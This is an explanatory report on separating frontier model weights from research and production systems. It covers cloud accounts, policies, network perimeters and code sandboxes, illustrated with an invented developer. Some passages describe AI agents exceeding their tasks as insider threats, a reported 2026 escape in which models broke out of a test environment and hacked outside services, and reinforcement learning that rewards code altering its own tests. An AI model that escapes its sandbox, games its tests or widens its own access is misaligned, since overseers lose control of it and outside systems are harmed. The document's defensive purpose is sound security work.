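# Isolating frontier model weights and training infrastructure from research and deployment environments

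## What is being separated, and from whom

A large AI model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model without the company that made it. Developers of frontier models (those that match or exceed the best capabilities of their time) therefore try to keep the weights of their closed models separate from the systems where staff write code and run experiments, and from public-facing systems. They use familiar computer security tools, such as separate cloud accounts, restricted networks and permissions that expire. Protecting weights is harder than guarding an ordinary trade secret because the company must copy, move and run the files every day to benefit from them.

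### Weights and checkpoints

The larger model from Poolside, a company that builds models for programming, has 225.8 billion weights, or parameters, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) puts Kimi K3, whose weights anyone may download, at 2.8 trillion. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the models take up about 450 gigabytes and 5.6 terabytes, so either would fit on one large hard disk.

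The files are worth far more than their size suggests. The US research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) once the weights exist. Models and prices have changed since, but a thief would still pay only to run the model, not to train it. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, though RAND warns that the weights themselves might reveal it. The developer could no longer supervise how the stolen model was used. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says that people who hold a model's weights can bypass its safeguards.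 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts the same for stolen weights, whose holders would have no reputation or licence to lose.

A developer has other secrets, most importantly the techniques that make training efficient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas weights are discrete files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Isolation therefore works better for weights than for these techniques.

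A model seldom has only one set of weight files, however. Training runs for weeks on machines that can fail, so developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Poolside built the final base version of its smaller model by averaging the last ten checkpoints from one training stage. Late checkpoints like these can be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, so each needs the same protection.

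### Who reads the weights, stage by stage

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of it. Poolside used 6,144 specialised processors, called GPUs or accelerators, to train its larger model on more than 30 trillion tokens of text. The training software splits the model across many GPUs, which exchange results over a fast internal network, so no single GPU holds the whole model. At this stage, the GPUs and the storage system that receives the checkpoints read the weights. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, does not need to read the weights, but it controls every machine that holds them.

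Reinforcement learning increases the number of machines that need access to the weights. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. One group of machines, the trainer, updates the weights while another, the inference engine, runs the model to generate new attempts. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the inference engine in most such systems holds its own copy of the weights, which the system must convert or transfer after every update. The trainer's machines also hold the working data of training, and *WeightBridge* (2026) notes that a training copy therefore often needs more processors than an inference copy, so the two groups divide the model differently.

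Designs for the transfer vary. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a coordinating program relays new weights from the trainer to the inference servers. *Relax* (2026) uses a separate service dedicated to the transfer, and *RLAX* (2025) keeps several recent snapshots in the memory of intermediate servers, from which inference machines fetch the latest. In all three, weights cross between groups of machines throughout the run, and the programs that transfer them must have access to them. *Avalon-M1* avoids this traffic by having one engine with one copy of the weights alternate between training and inference. It does this to save memory and keep the two modes consistent, but having fewer copies also leaves fewer places to guard. Closed developers disclose less about their clusters, which may differ from these published designs.

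Reinforcement learning is a second complication because a model learning to program has to run the code it writes. This untrusted code runs close to the company's most sensitive files.

Evaluation follows training and in practice overlaps with it. A team loads a checkpoint onto inference servers and tests it. The testers need only the model's answers, so only the servers have to read the weights. Researchers who fine-tune the model (train it further for some purpose) need more access, because their jobs read the old weights and write new ones. Internal use comes next or at the same time. Poolside's staff let AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) design and run experiments, monitor training runs and analyse the results. Here too, only the servers that run the agents have to read weights.

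At release, customers usually reach the model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns output, and the servers behind it hold the weights. Some developers also let another organisation run the model on its own premises, which takes the weights out of the developer's buildings. Developers may also release compressed versions of a model. Poolside made three kinds of compressed version of its smaller model so that it could run on devices with little memory. That model's weights are public, but each compressed version of a closed model is a smaller file that is easier to steal and keeps most of the original's value.

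### Why the weights cannot go in a safe

Model weights cannot be kept offline, because nearly all their usefulness comes from running them. Customers must be able to send requests to the machines that hold them, and researchers need them on research machines to develop the next model. Some other digital secrets can stay offline almost all the time, and OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives two examples. A root certificate authority can permanently disconnect the master key that underpins browsers' trust in websites, and split it so that several people must meet to reassemble it. Cryptocurrency owners can do something similar with a "cold wallet". Encryption protects stored weights, but a machine has to decrypt them before the model can answer anything. Special chips can use a small cryptographic key without ever releasing it, but OpenAI notes that they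 support only a limited range of operations.

According to RAND's analysis, most uses of a model do not require free access to read the full weights. If people and programs can get what they need through a narrow interface, such as text for a customer or scores for a tester, fewer machines must read the weights and fewer people can control those machines. Much of the isolation work consists of finding out who really needs read access.

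### Three environments with different needs

The research environment is where staff and AI agents write code and run experiments. The training cluster consists of the linked accelerators, storage and scheduling software used to train models. The production environment serves released models to users. RAND distinguishes five environments (training, research on large trained models, internal deployment, public API and on-premises deployment), but the conflict is clearest between research and production.

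Researchers constantly install new software and try unusual configurations, and they want to look inside the model. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the workloads as diverse and rapidly evolving, and says the company sometimes has to allow exceptions to its rules, with other controls to compensate. Production, by contrast, needs few changes, each of them tested, and few people able to make them. The training cluster fits neither pattern well, because a long run needs stability but researchers supply its code and want to inspect its results.

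Poolside shows how strong the incentive to join the environments can be. The company notes in its report that research and production often have separate code bases because they need different degrees of flexibility, but it argues for a single one. A successful experiment can then reach production when someone changes a configuration setting. Poolside credits this way of working for taking its smaller model from the start of training to release in five weeks. A company could share code between the environments without sharing access to weights, but every check between experiment and release slows this process. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group on protecting AI from the most capable states, says in *Security* (2025) that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount.

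### Accounts, identities and roles

Most of these systems run in the cloud, on computers that a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft rents out and manages. A cloud account is a container for what a customer rents. It has its own users, permissions and spending limits, and by default what is in one account cannot touch what is in another. (On Microsoft's Azure the nearest equivalent is a subscription, on Google Cloud a project.)

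Inside an account, every request comes from an identity, which may be a person, a program or a machine. The identity proves itself with a credential: a password, a hardware key, or a long string of characters that a program presents. Its permissions determine what it can do. Administrators can give a person permissions permanently, which engineers call standing access, but anyone who steals that person's credential then gets all of those permissions. Alternatively, an identity can take on a role, which is a set of permissions for a particular job. When it does, the cloud provider issues a temporary credential that expires after a set time, often about an hour.

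In 2024, OpenAI described a system in which staff requested access to resources through an internal service. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person and expired unless renewed. A stolen laptop would then give a thief only the access its owner had at that moment, which would be much less than all the access the owner had ever needed.

### The control plane and the data path

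The control plane is the management interface through which engineers send commands to a cloud provider. When an engineer requests a new disk, for example, the provider's software creates the disk, attaches it to a machine and records who may read it. The data path carries the contents through network links, storage systems and the connections between processors.

An attacker may come through the data path or the control plane, and defending one does little to protect the other. On the data path, the attacker tries to reach a machine that holds the weights and send them out over the network. An attacker who controls the control plane may not need to touch that machine, because they can change the rules, for instance by giving another identity the right to read the storage. A cluster with no route to the internet is still exposed if a person on the internet can log in to the interface that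 creates routes. OpenAI has written that management networks need isolation similar to that of the systems they manage, since no one can run computing infrastructure without access to it.

The automated pipelines that build and configure infrastructure belong on the control-plane side. Their credentials can alter whole clusters, which makes them tempting targets. OpenAI restricts who can create or start these pipelines and requires several approvals to merge new code into the branch they deploy from. On the data path, OpenAI allows outgoing connections only to listed destinations.

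### The attackers

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, from amateurs to the best-equipped states, and matched each group with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. It listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights and interviewed 32 experts about how feasible each was for each group. The feasibility scores pool their judgements, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

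The outside criminal begins with no access and looks for unpatched software, a leaked password or an employee who will click on a link. Employees already have access, and some do harm through carelessness. Thiergart said in May 2025, for example, that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, where none of the data centre's protections apply. Other employees do harm deliberately. RAND groups disgruntled employees with well-known criminal gangs because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

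State services can use both routes. They can afford to find unknown software flaws and reuse them against many targets, so each further operation costs little. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes states that seek access to US AI technology by recruiting insiders or by placing their own people through deceptive remote hiring, and gives North Korean operatives as the example. Background checks may not catch them. Many security plans have not covered this kind of attacker. One standard from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, according to wording quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had found OpenAI and Anthropic exposed to state hackers. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its account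 in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

The developer depends on other companies' code, hardware and data centres, and an attacker who compromises one of these suppliers, possibly without the supplier knowing, can exploit the developer's trust in it. Cloud providers are a special case because their engineers run the machines underneath the customer's accounts. OpenAI asked for controls that keep weights out of reach of unauthorised cloud staff and anyone who has stolen their credentials. Dividing the work among more accounts at the same provider does not give this protection.

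The newest attacker is the AI agent that goes beyond its task. Like an employee, it works inside the company with credentials someone gave it, and Thiergart proposes treating such systems as a new kind of insider threat. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses an example laboratory whose deployed model occasionally receives access to fairly sensitive internal resources, and can gain wider access while it is deployed. Such an attack occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports.

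It is hard to say how often weights have been stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one leak of a leading model, arguably two, but a leak may come from someone who received the files legitimately. National security experts also told RAND that most operations by the best-resourced states never become public, so the lack of documented thefts is weak evidence that weights are secure.

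### Theft, tampering and lateral movement

Theft leaves the original weights in place, and the developer may never notice. Tampering changes the weights, or the data and code that produce them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results of theft or alteration. Theft and tampering call for different defences. A thief needs read access and a way to carry out a large amount of data, so limits on outgoing data hinder theft. They do nothing to prevent tampering, which requires write access and can involve only a small change. A reliable record of where each checkpoint came from helps against tampering. Poolside can trace every checkpoint to the training run that produced it, which would help expose a substituted file as long as the intruder cannot also edit the record.

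RAND deliberately limited its 2024 study to theft and copying. Thiergart thinks sabotage will matter more as rivals catch up, because a competitor with an equally good model gains little by stealing yours but may gain a lot by quietly slowing you down. Her argument depends on a forecast that AI systems will soon do much of AI research, so that losing a few weeks could decide a race. She cites no case of such sabotage.

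Thieves and saboteurs rarely break directly into the system they want. They get into something minor first, such as a laptop, a test server or a forgotten tool, and use what they find there to reach the next system, a process called lateral movement. RAND accounted for this in its scoring by counting an attack as a success if it brought the intruder closer to the weights, even if it could not reach them alone. After the July incident, OpenAI set out a requirement to limit lateral movement in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company now designs its controls so that a single compromised workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

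Separation is difficult in a training cluster because many of the connections are necessary. The trainer has to reach the inference servers, the evaluation team's jobs have to fetch checkpoints, and the pipeline has to configure all of them. An intruder who takes over any of these programs can use the connections it already has.

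## How separate cloud accounts and sandboxes divide the work

An intruder can move only between connected systems, so a developer who wants to protect model weights must first decide which systems may reach each other. The most detailed advice on this from a cloud provider is *Organizing Your AWS Environment Using Multiple Accounts* (Amazon Web Services [AWS], 2025). It recommends giving each production workload, or each small set of related workloads, its own account and keeping production separate from development and testing. AWS bases this advice on the experience of thousands of customers but gives no figures on how many breaches the layout prevented or contained.

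AWS also wrote most of its machine-learning advice to protect a different asset, the company data used to build models. Its newer guide, *AWS Security Reference Architecture (AWS SRA) – AI security* (2026), focuses on the layer through which customers access models and tools and does not cover the infrastructure underneath. A frontier developer therefore has to adapt the guidance, and in one or two places reverse it.

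### What an account boundary gives by default

One AWS account cannot access another's resources until someone explicitly grants access. An engineer with full administrative rights over a company's account for experiments therefore has no rights over its account for customer-facing servers, and neither does anyone who steals that engineer's credentials. Encryption keys also belong to an account, so a program in another account that obtained an encrypted file would still need permission to use the key.

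Each account also has its own quotas, which limit how many resources it can create and how fast it can send requests to AWS. A runaway experiment can use up the research account's quota without affecting production's. Each account keeps its own activity log, so a burst of file reads at night is easier to notice in an account that holds only weights than in one that hundreds of researchers use for everything.

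Extra accounts are free, and AWS says the right number may be a few or thousands, but they take work to manage. AWS has seen customers need so many accounts to run one workload that the complexity contributed to security incidents.

The account boundary covers permissions, but it does not stop a machine inside the account from sending files to an internet address, so the network needs its own rules.

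Azure and Google Cloud offer similar tools. Azure collects subscriptions into management groups, Google collects projects into folders, and both let a company apply rules to a whole group. But an administrator can also grant a permission on a group, and everything below the group inherits it. A company that keeps its weights in a Google project therefore has to check who has permissions on the folders above the project as well as on the project itself.

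### A developer with nine accounts

Larkfield, an invented company, trains one large model, sells API access to it and employs a few hundred researchers. It bases its layout on AWS's guidance but handles the weights differently.

*AWS accounts*, a page in AWS's guide to building machine-learning platforms, proposes five accounts: shared services, data management, data science, testing and production. Data scientists build, train and evaluate models in the data science account. They have read-only access to the testing account, and automated pipelines put finished models into production. The shared services account holds the common code, software packages and models. *Guidance for Multi-Account Machine Learning Model Governance on AWS* follows the same pattern and gives data scientists access to the model files in the shared account.

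That arrangement suits a bank building a credit risk model, because the bank's customer records are probably worth more than the model. At Larkfield, the same permission would let any researcher copy the weights, the company's most valuable asset. Larkfield therefore moves the weights into a separate account and gives researchers no permission to read them. This follows AWS's more general advice to keep sensitive data in dedicated accounts so that as few people and programs as possible can reach it.

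| Account | What it holds | Who may enter | Which connections exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | The list of accounts and the organisation-wide policies; no other work | A handful of administrators | Can take on a role in every other account |
| Logs | Copies of every account's activity records | A few security staff, read-only | Receives records from all accounts |
| Sandbox | Public data and open-source software | Any engineer, with nearly full rights | The internet; sends activity records to logs |
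| Research | Source code, experiments, small models, AI agents | Researchers and their agents | Sends code to build and job requests to training; receives results |
| Training | Accelerators, scheduler, checkpoints in use; code sandboxes on separate machines | A small operations team, on request | Gets software from build; reads and writes checkpoints in the weight store |
| Weight store | Authoritative copies of the weights and their encryption keys | Nobody routinely; two people must approve a visit | Serves training, evaluation and production |
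| Build | Deployment pipelines, tested software, copies of approved packages | Pipeline administrators | Takes code from research; supplies software to research, training, evaluation and production |
| Evaluation | Servers that run checkpoints under test | Operators, on request; testers see only the model's output | Reads chosen checkpoints; sends scores to research |
| Production | Servers that answer customers | An on-call team, on request | Reads released weights; accepts customer requests |

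Every connection to the weight store depends on a cross-account role, which lets a named identity in one account act in another within set limits.

Researchers can keep small models in their own account. To fine-tune or examine the frontier model, they submit a job to the training account and get the results back. AWS warns that a data science account that receives production data must protect it as production would. The same reasoning applies to weights, so the research account would need much stricter controls once someone copied a frontier checkpoint into it.

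The build account is separate because a pipeline touches both test and production systems. AWS notes that if the pipeline ran inside production, production would need access to the test environments, and says that production should generally not depend on anything outside it. *Setting up secure, well-governed machine learning environments on AWS* gives another reason for the separation: if developers cannot configure the pipeline they use, they cannot remove the security checks it runs on their code.

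A real developer would also need accounts for sign-in, networking and monitoring. These shared services are among the weakest points of the design.

### Rules above the accounts

Someone could connect the nine accounts and undo their separation. An administrator in the research account could also open its storage to the public, perhaps by mistake. Organisation-wide policies limit what even an administrator can do. One type on AWS is the service control policy, which a company normally attaches to a group of accounts with similar needs.

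A service control policy never grants permissions. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, a user in an account can perform an action only if both the user's own permissions and every policy above the account allow it. If a policy above the research account forbids public storage, even a research administrator with every permission AWS offers cannot create any.

AWS shows this in a small demonstration, using a policy that forbids an account to create endpoints, the servers that answer requests to a model. A standard example run in the account trained a text classifier, but AWS refused to deploy it and returned an access error. Larkfield could use the same policy to keep models in the research account from becoming unofficial services. Another AWS example blocks any training job whose owner has not placed it in a private network.

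The policies have exemptions, and these matter more for weights than for most data:

- They do not apply to the management account at all.
- They do not restrict service-linked roles, through which AWS's own services act on a customer's behalf.
- They do not bind outsiders. If someone at Larkfield attaches a rule to a storage area that lets in an identity from another company, Larkfield's service control policies have no effect on that visitor.

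AWS addresses the last of these with a second kind of policy, the resource control policy, which limits who can reach the resources themselves. Larkfield could use one to stop anyone outside the company from reading the weight store, even if an employee later attaches a rule that allows it. Resource control policies do not cover the management account either, and they do not restrict service-linked roles, according to AWS documentation cited in a reply to the AWS forum question *Do any permission policy types apply to service-linked roles*. They also work with only some AWS services. For the rest, the company has to attach a rule to each resource separately.

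If an administrator switches off service control policies for the organisation, AWS detaches all of them at once. Switching them back on restores only a default policy that allows everything, and the company has to reattach its own by hand. Larkfield should keep its policies as code in a repository, so that it can restore them quickly, and raise an alarm if anyone disables them. A badly written policy can also lock staff out of services they need, so AWS recommends trying each change on a test account, then on one real account, before applying it to the whole group.

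### Closing the network

The next layer controls where machines can send data. AWS's *Security and compliance* advises public bodies to run machine-learning components in an isolated private network with no internet access. Larkfield does this for its training account.

The training machines still have to reach storage, and cloud storage services normally have public addresses. A private endpoint connects the private network to one cloud service without sending traffic over the public internet. The endpoint's own policy can also limit who uses it and which storage they can reach through it.

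Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* gives similar advice for GKE, Google's service for running programs in containers. It recommends using machines with no traffic to or from the public internet by default. It also recommends blocking traffic between groups of containers and out to the internet, then allowing only the connections an application needs.

Google also offers VPC Service Controls, which puts a perimeter around a customer's cloud resources. Google claims that attackers cannot take data out of the perimeter even with stolen credentials. This protection applies only to requests made to Google's cloud services, so a developer also needs network rules to control ordinary connections to other internet addresses.

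Denying outbound traffic by default stops researchers from downloading software packages from public sites, as they usually would. The company has to keep its own copies of approved packages, which Larkfield does in the build account. Each exception to the default also gives an intruder a possible way to send data out. Some developers also cap the amount of data that can leave.

### A perimeter around the data

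AWS combines these layers in what it calls a data perimeter. *Building a Data Perimeter on AWS* recommends that a company should allow a request only if it comes from a trusted identity, goes to a trusted resource and travels over an expected network.

A company has to enforce this in several places, because a request involves an identity, a network and a resource, and the attacker may control any of them. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* breaks the rule into six objectives. The last column of the table applies them to Larkfield.

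| Objective | Enforced by | What it would stop at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted identities reach our resources | Resource control policy | An outsider reading weights after an employee shares the storage by mistake |
| Only trusted identities use our network | Private endpoint policy | Malicious software in training that uses an attacker's own cloud credentials |
| Our identities reach only trusted resources | Service control policy | An employee copying a checkpoint to a personal account |
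| Our network reaches only trusted resources | Private endpoint policy | A training machine writing to storage outside the company |
| Our identities work only from expected networks | Service control policy | A thief using a stolen credential from home |
| Our resources answer only expected networks | Resource control policy | Any request to the weight store from the public internet |

Some of the objectives overlap. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* describes endpoint policies and service control policies that block the same unintended access, and presents this duplication as defence in depth. If an engineer gets one policy wrong, the other may still block the access.

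A company has to define "trusted" and "expected" carefully. AWS says in a blog post on network perimeters that the definitions may have to include AWS services acting on the company's behalf, and sometimes business partners. Each addition widens the perimeter. Some of the conditions AWS offers work with only some of its services, and AWS warns that using them with others can produce unintended results.

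The easiest mistake for a company protecting weights is to trust its whole organisation. Larkfield's sandbox account is in the same organisation as its weight store, so if the perimeter around the weight store admits any identity in that organisation, every sandbox user meets the first condition. AWS also lets customers limit trust to a group of accounts or a single account, so Larkfield should set the weight store to accept only identities from training, evaluation and production.

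Even then, the perimeter is coarse. An operator who reads the weights from the training account over the training network meets all three conditions, and so does an intruder who has taken over that operator's session. AWS says data perimeters do not replace detailed permissions, so a company still has to keep removing unneeded permissions.

### Two things called a sandbox

Engineers use "sandbox" to mean either a kind of account or a kind of container, and the two protect a company in nearly opposite ways.

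A sandbox account is for experimenting. AWS suggests one for each engineer or small team, with a spending limit, nearly full administrative rights and possibly open access to the internet. An intruder should find little worth stealing there, because the account normally has no connection to the company's internal networks and the company does not allow private data or proprietary code in it. AWS describes companies relying on usage agreements as well as technical controls to keep such material out, but an agreement will not stop an engineer from pasting in a file. Some companies periodically delete everything in their sandbox accounts, which limits how long a pasted file stays there.

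AWS says that a company should never turn a sandbox account into a development or production account. Nobody knows what people installed there while the rules were loose. Work that needs the company's own code belongs in a development account, which at Larkfield is the research account.

A code sandbox is a container or virtual machine where untrusted code can run without reaching anything outside it. A neighboring machine may hold something very valuable, so the protection depends entirely on how strong the sandbox's isolation is. Code in a code sandbox should have almost no freedom, unlike a person in a sandbox account, who has a lot.

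### Running code that a model wrote

A training cluster needs code sandboxes because reinforcement learning scores a model's code by running it. If the task is to fix a bug, for example, another program runs the model's fix against tests. A large training run repeats this many thousands of times, too often for a person to read the code first.

Most of that code will be harmless or broken, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so if a program can raise its score by altering the tests or reading the answers, training may make the model more likely to write such programs. The final scoring should therefore happen outside the sandbox, where the code cannot change the result. Models can also break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed.

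The code does not need to run near the weights, because it leaves the inference engine as text and only a score and perhaps some error messages have to come back. Larkfield runs it on separate machines in the training account, with no route to the internet and no permission to read checkpoints. Moving these machines to a tenth account would be an easy improvement, because one mistaken permission inside the training account could then not give them access to the weights.

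The three common ways to confine such code differ mainly in what the code shares with the host machine. Google recommends running code generated by AI agents in Google Cloud's Agent Sandbox, which uses either GKE Sandbox (a user-space kernel) or Kata Containers (small virtual machines). Google's guide does not compare the two.

An ordinary container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. Programs open files and send data through the kernel, which handles several hundred kinds of request. A flaw in how it handles any one of them may let a program out of its container and into the host. Containers are popular for running a company's own code because they start quickly and use few resources, but they are the weakest of the three options for code that nobody has read.

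A user-space kernel is a program that runs between the contained code and the host's kernel. It handles most of the code's requests itself and makes only a limited set of its own requests to the host's kernel. To escape, the code usually has to exploit one flaw in the user-space kernel and another in the host. This arrangement slows programs down, mainly those that read many small files or use the network heavily, and some software fails because the user-space kernel does not support every request.

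A small virtual machine gives each piece of code its own kernel and uses the processor's virtualisation features to isolate it from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the virtualisation software, which is much smaller than a full operating system. Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start than containers, and that adds up over thousands of short runs. They also need servers that support virtualisation, and some rented machines do not.

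For Larkfield, small virtual machines are the natural choice where the servers allow them, and a user-space kernel is the alternative where they don't. The network settings matter just as much, because a strongly confined program with an open internet connection can still send out everything it can read, and it may attack other companies' systems without escaping its sandbox.

### Following an intruder through the layout

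If a thief steals a Larkfield researcher's credential, it opens the research account, but only from an expected network, so the thief probably has to control the researcher's laptop as well. The account holds source code, experimental results and small models. Losing these would hurt, because they contain many of the techniques that make training efficient. The weight store, however, accepts no identity from the research account. If Larkfield kept everything in one account, a single badly written permission might be enough to let the thief reach the weights.

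The thief's most promising remaining route is the one researchers use every day to submit jobs to the training account. A job on the large model runs code on machines that read its weights, then returns results to the research account. Separating the accounts doesn't stop a malicious job, because Larkfield created this connection on purpose. The company therefore has to accept only reviewed code for jobs that touch the large model and restrict what they return, for example to short tables of numbers. An AI agent that exceeds its task is in the same position as the thief, since it works in the research account with similar permissions.

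An attacker who starts in a sandbox account gains less. They can find open-source software and run up some charges before the budget limit triggers an alarm.

An operator in the training account can still access the weights, and so can two approved people who open the weight store together. The layout limits access to fewer people and records what they do.

### The account above the guardrails

The management account is the most dangerous one to lose control of. When a company creates a new account in its organisation, AWS by default adds a role there that users of the management account can assume. Service control policies do not restrict what those users do within the management account, and an administrator there can rewrite the policies for all the other accounts. At Larkfield, anyone who takes over the management account can bypass the separation between the other eight.

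AWS recommends running no ordinary work in the management account and giving access only to a small group of highly trusted people. Companies can also move many administrative duties out of it by naming another account as the delegated administrator for some AWS services. That account then manages those services across the whole organisation and, unlike the management account, is subject to service control policies.

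Some access has to remain for emergencies, such as a failure or compromise of the company's sign-in system. AWS advises creating at least two emergency users, in case one is unavailable. Often one trusted person has the password and another has the hardware key, so neither can get in alone. Any use of these emergency users should set off an alarm. Their role has to be able to bypass the normal policies to be useful in an emergency, so the security of the weights depends on those two people.

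A more drastic solution is to put the weight store in a second organisation, with its own management account. AWS thinks most customers do best with one organisation for production and another for testing changes, because each additional organisation needs its own copy of the policies, and those copies can become inconsistent. It makes an exception for governments and defence companies that keep data at different classification levels, for whom separate organisations may be easier than separating everything within one. The same exception could reasonably apply to frontier weights. A second organisation would protect them if the main management account were compromised, provided it had different administrators and a separate sign-in system, though the connections to training, evaluation and production would remain.

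### Shared services reconnect the accounts

Larkfield runs some services once for the whole company so that staff don't need nine passwords and the security team doesn't have to search nine sets of logs. Each of these services crosses the boundaries between accounts. AWS likewise says that it generally makes little sense to have separate production and non-production versions of accounts for shared infrastructure.

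Sign-in is the most sensitive of these services. AWS recommends using one identity provider with temporary credentials for all accounts, which is better than leaving old passwords in nine places. But anyone who controls the identity provider can sign in as any employee. To reduce this risk, AWS recommends running the service in an identity account isolated from all other work and requiring a second proof of identity from every user. Larkfield can also require separate approval for access to the weight store, through a system that the identity provider's administrators do not control.

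Logging collects records from every account in one place. An intruder who can delete these records can hide what they did, so AWS recommends storing them in a dedicated account with rules that prevent anyone from changing or deleting files. Logs may also carry sensitive data out of a protected account. For example, a training program that crashes might write part of its memory to a log. AWS advises filtering logs that may contain sensitive data before they leave the protected area.

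Monitoring tools need to look into all the accounts. AWS offers two standard permission sets for people who should not change anything. ViewOnlyAccess shows what resources exist and their descriptions, while ReadOnlyAccess also allows reading the contents. The difference may matter little to a company mainly concerned with keeping its systems running, since neither set lets an auditor break anything, but anyone who can read model weights can steal a copy. Larkfield should therefore give its monitoring staff only ViewOnlyAccess in the weight store, and encrypt the weights with a key that no monitoring identity can use.

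Research, training and production all install outside software from the package mirror, which holds the approved copies, so one malicious package there can reach all three. AWS notes that production systems only need to read finished software, while the pipeline needs permission to write it, and a company can limit each account accordingly. AWS also suggests using several shared services accounts where functions need secure isolation. One of its machine-learning guides puts packages, models and deployment pipelines in a single shared account, but another gives the pipelines an account of their own. Larkfield keeps packages and pipelines together in build. This is convenient, but it would be better to separate them, because a flaw in the package server might expose the pipelines.

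### Joined networks and shared machines

Account permissions control requests to the cloud provider, such as reading a file from storage, but not direct network connections between machines. If Larkfield's engineers connect the private networks of research and training (called peering), a researcher's machine may be able to reach a training server without sending AWS a request, even though the accounts still look as separate as before.

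Companies often join networks this way because it makes other work easier. AWS recommends a central network account that routes traffic between accounts. To control the risk, it suggests sending that traffic through an inspection point and logging connections between joined networks. It also offers a tool that traces network paths across accounts. Larkfield can avoid most of the problem by never peering its research and training networks. Researchers only need to submit jobs and collect results, and a single narrow service can handle both.

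Separate accounts can still share a computer, because cloud providers divide physical servers among customers. A build job in one account may run on the same processor as another customer's program. Keeping the two apart depends on the hardware and the provider's software, and researchers have found flaws in both. The large providers all rent out servers reserved for one customer, at a higher price. Big training jobs usually fill whole machines anyway, so sharing matters most for smaller systems such as build servers and code sandboxes.

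Google also offers confidential nodes, machines that encrypt data in memory so that the underlying software and Google's staff cannot read it. Google warns that these nodes do not protect against flaws in the customer's application or against authorised users with access to the machine. To reduce the risk from those users, it recommends strictly limiting administrative access, including who can open a command line on a machine that holds weights.

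## How roles and deployment pipelines cross the boundaries

Larkfield's accounts cannot reach one another by default, but a checkpoint has to move from the training account to the servers that answer customers. The company makes each connection with a cross-account role and leaves the routine work to deployment pipelines, the automated steps that build, test, approve and release software or a model. An intruder can use the same roles and pipelines, so Larkfield has to give each one only the access its job requires.

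### How a cross-account role works

When a production server starts, it has to load the released model from the weight store. The server runs under an identity in the production account called `serving`, which takes on a role in the weight store called `release-reader`. AWS's *IAM tutorial* walks through a similar arrangement for a developer who sometimes has to update another account's data. At Larkfield it takes five steps:

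1. An administrator of the weight store creates `release-reader` and gives it permission to read the released checkpoint.
2. The administrator attaches a trust policy to the role, which lists the identities that may take it on. The list contains only `serving`.
3. An administrator of the production account gives `serving` permission to request the role.
4. The server sends AWS the request. AWS checks the permission in production and the trust policy in the weight store, then returns a temporary credential. This consists of an identifier, a secret key and a session token, and it has an expiry time.
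5. The server uses the credential to fetch the files. AWS treats these requests as coming from `release-reader` until the credential expires.

A person who switches roles in AWS's web console temporarily loses their usual permissions, but a program can keep both sets of credentials and alternate between them. A hijacked server could read the weights as `release-reader` and then write them somewhere else as `serving`, so Larkfield also has to restrict where `serving` can write.

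According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a session lasts one hour by default. The caller can request anything from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets at between one and 12 hours. When a caller uses one role to assume another, as Larkfield's server does, AWS calls it role chaining and limits the new session to one hour. The server can work within that limit because it reads the weights only when it starts.

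Expiry makes a stolen credential less useful, but it does little against an intruder who stays on the server. AWS automatically renews the credentials it supplies to rented machines, and the intruder can use each new one. Even a short session may be long enough to steal a model, because copying 450 gigabytes at ten gigabits a second takes six minutes.

### The access rule

AWS refuses almost every request by default, and one applicable denial overrides any number of permissions. For a request *q* from an identity in one account to a resource in another, the rule is:

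**Allow(q) = ¬D(q) ∧ I(q) ∧ C(q) ∧ R(q) ∧ L(q)**

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The terms are:

- D: some policy explicitly denies the request.
- I: the caller's own policy allows it.
- C: every limit on the caller allows it, including service control policies and any limits on the role or session.
- R: the resource's policy allows this caller.
- L: every limit on the resource allows it, including resource control policies.

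When a server asks to take on a role, the role is the resource and its trust policy decides R.

AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* explains that AWS evaluates a cross-account request in both accounts and that both must allow it. In its example, a developer called Carlos mistakenly tries to save a file in another account's log storage. His own policy denies access to logs, so AWS refuses. He then tries the production storage he meant to use, and the request succeeds because his policy and the storage's policy both allow it.

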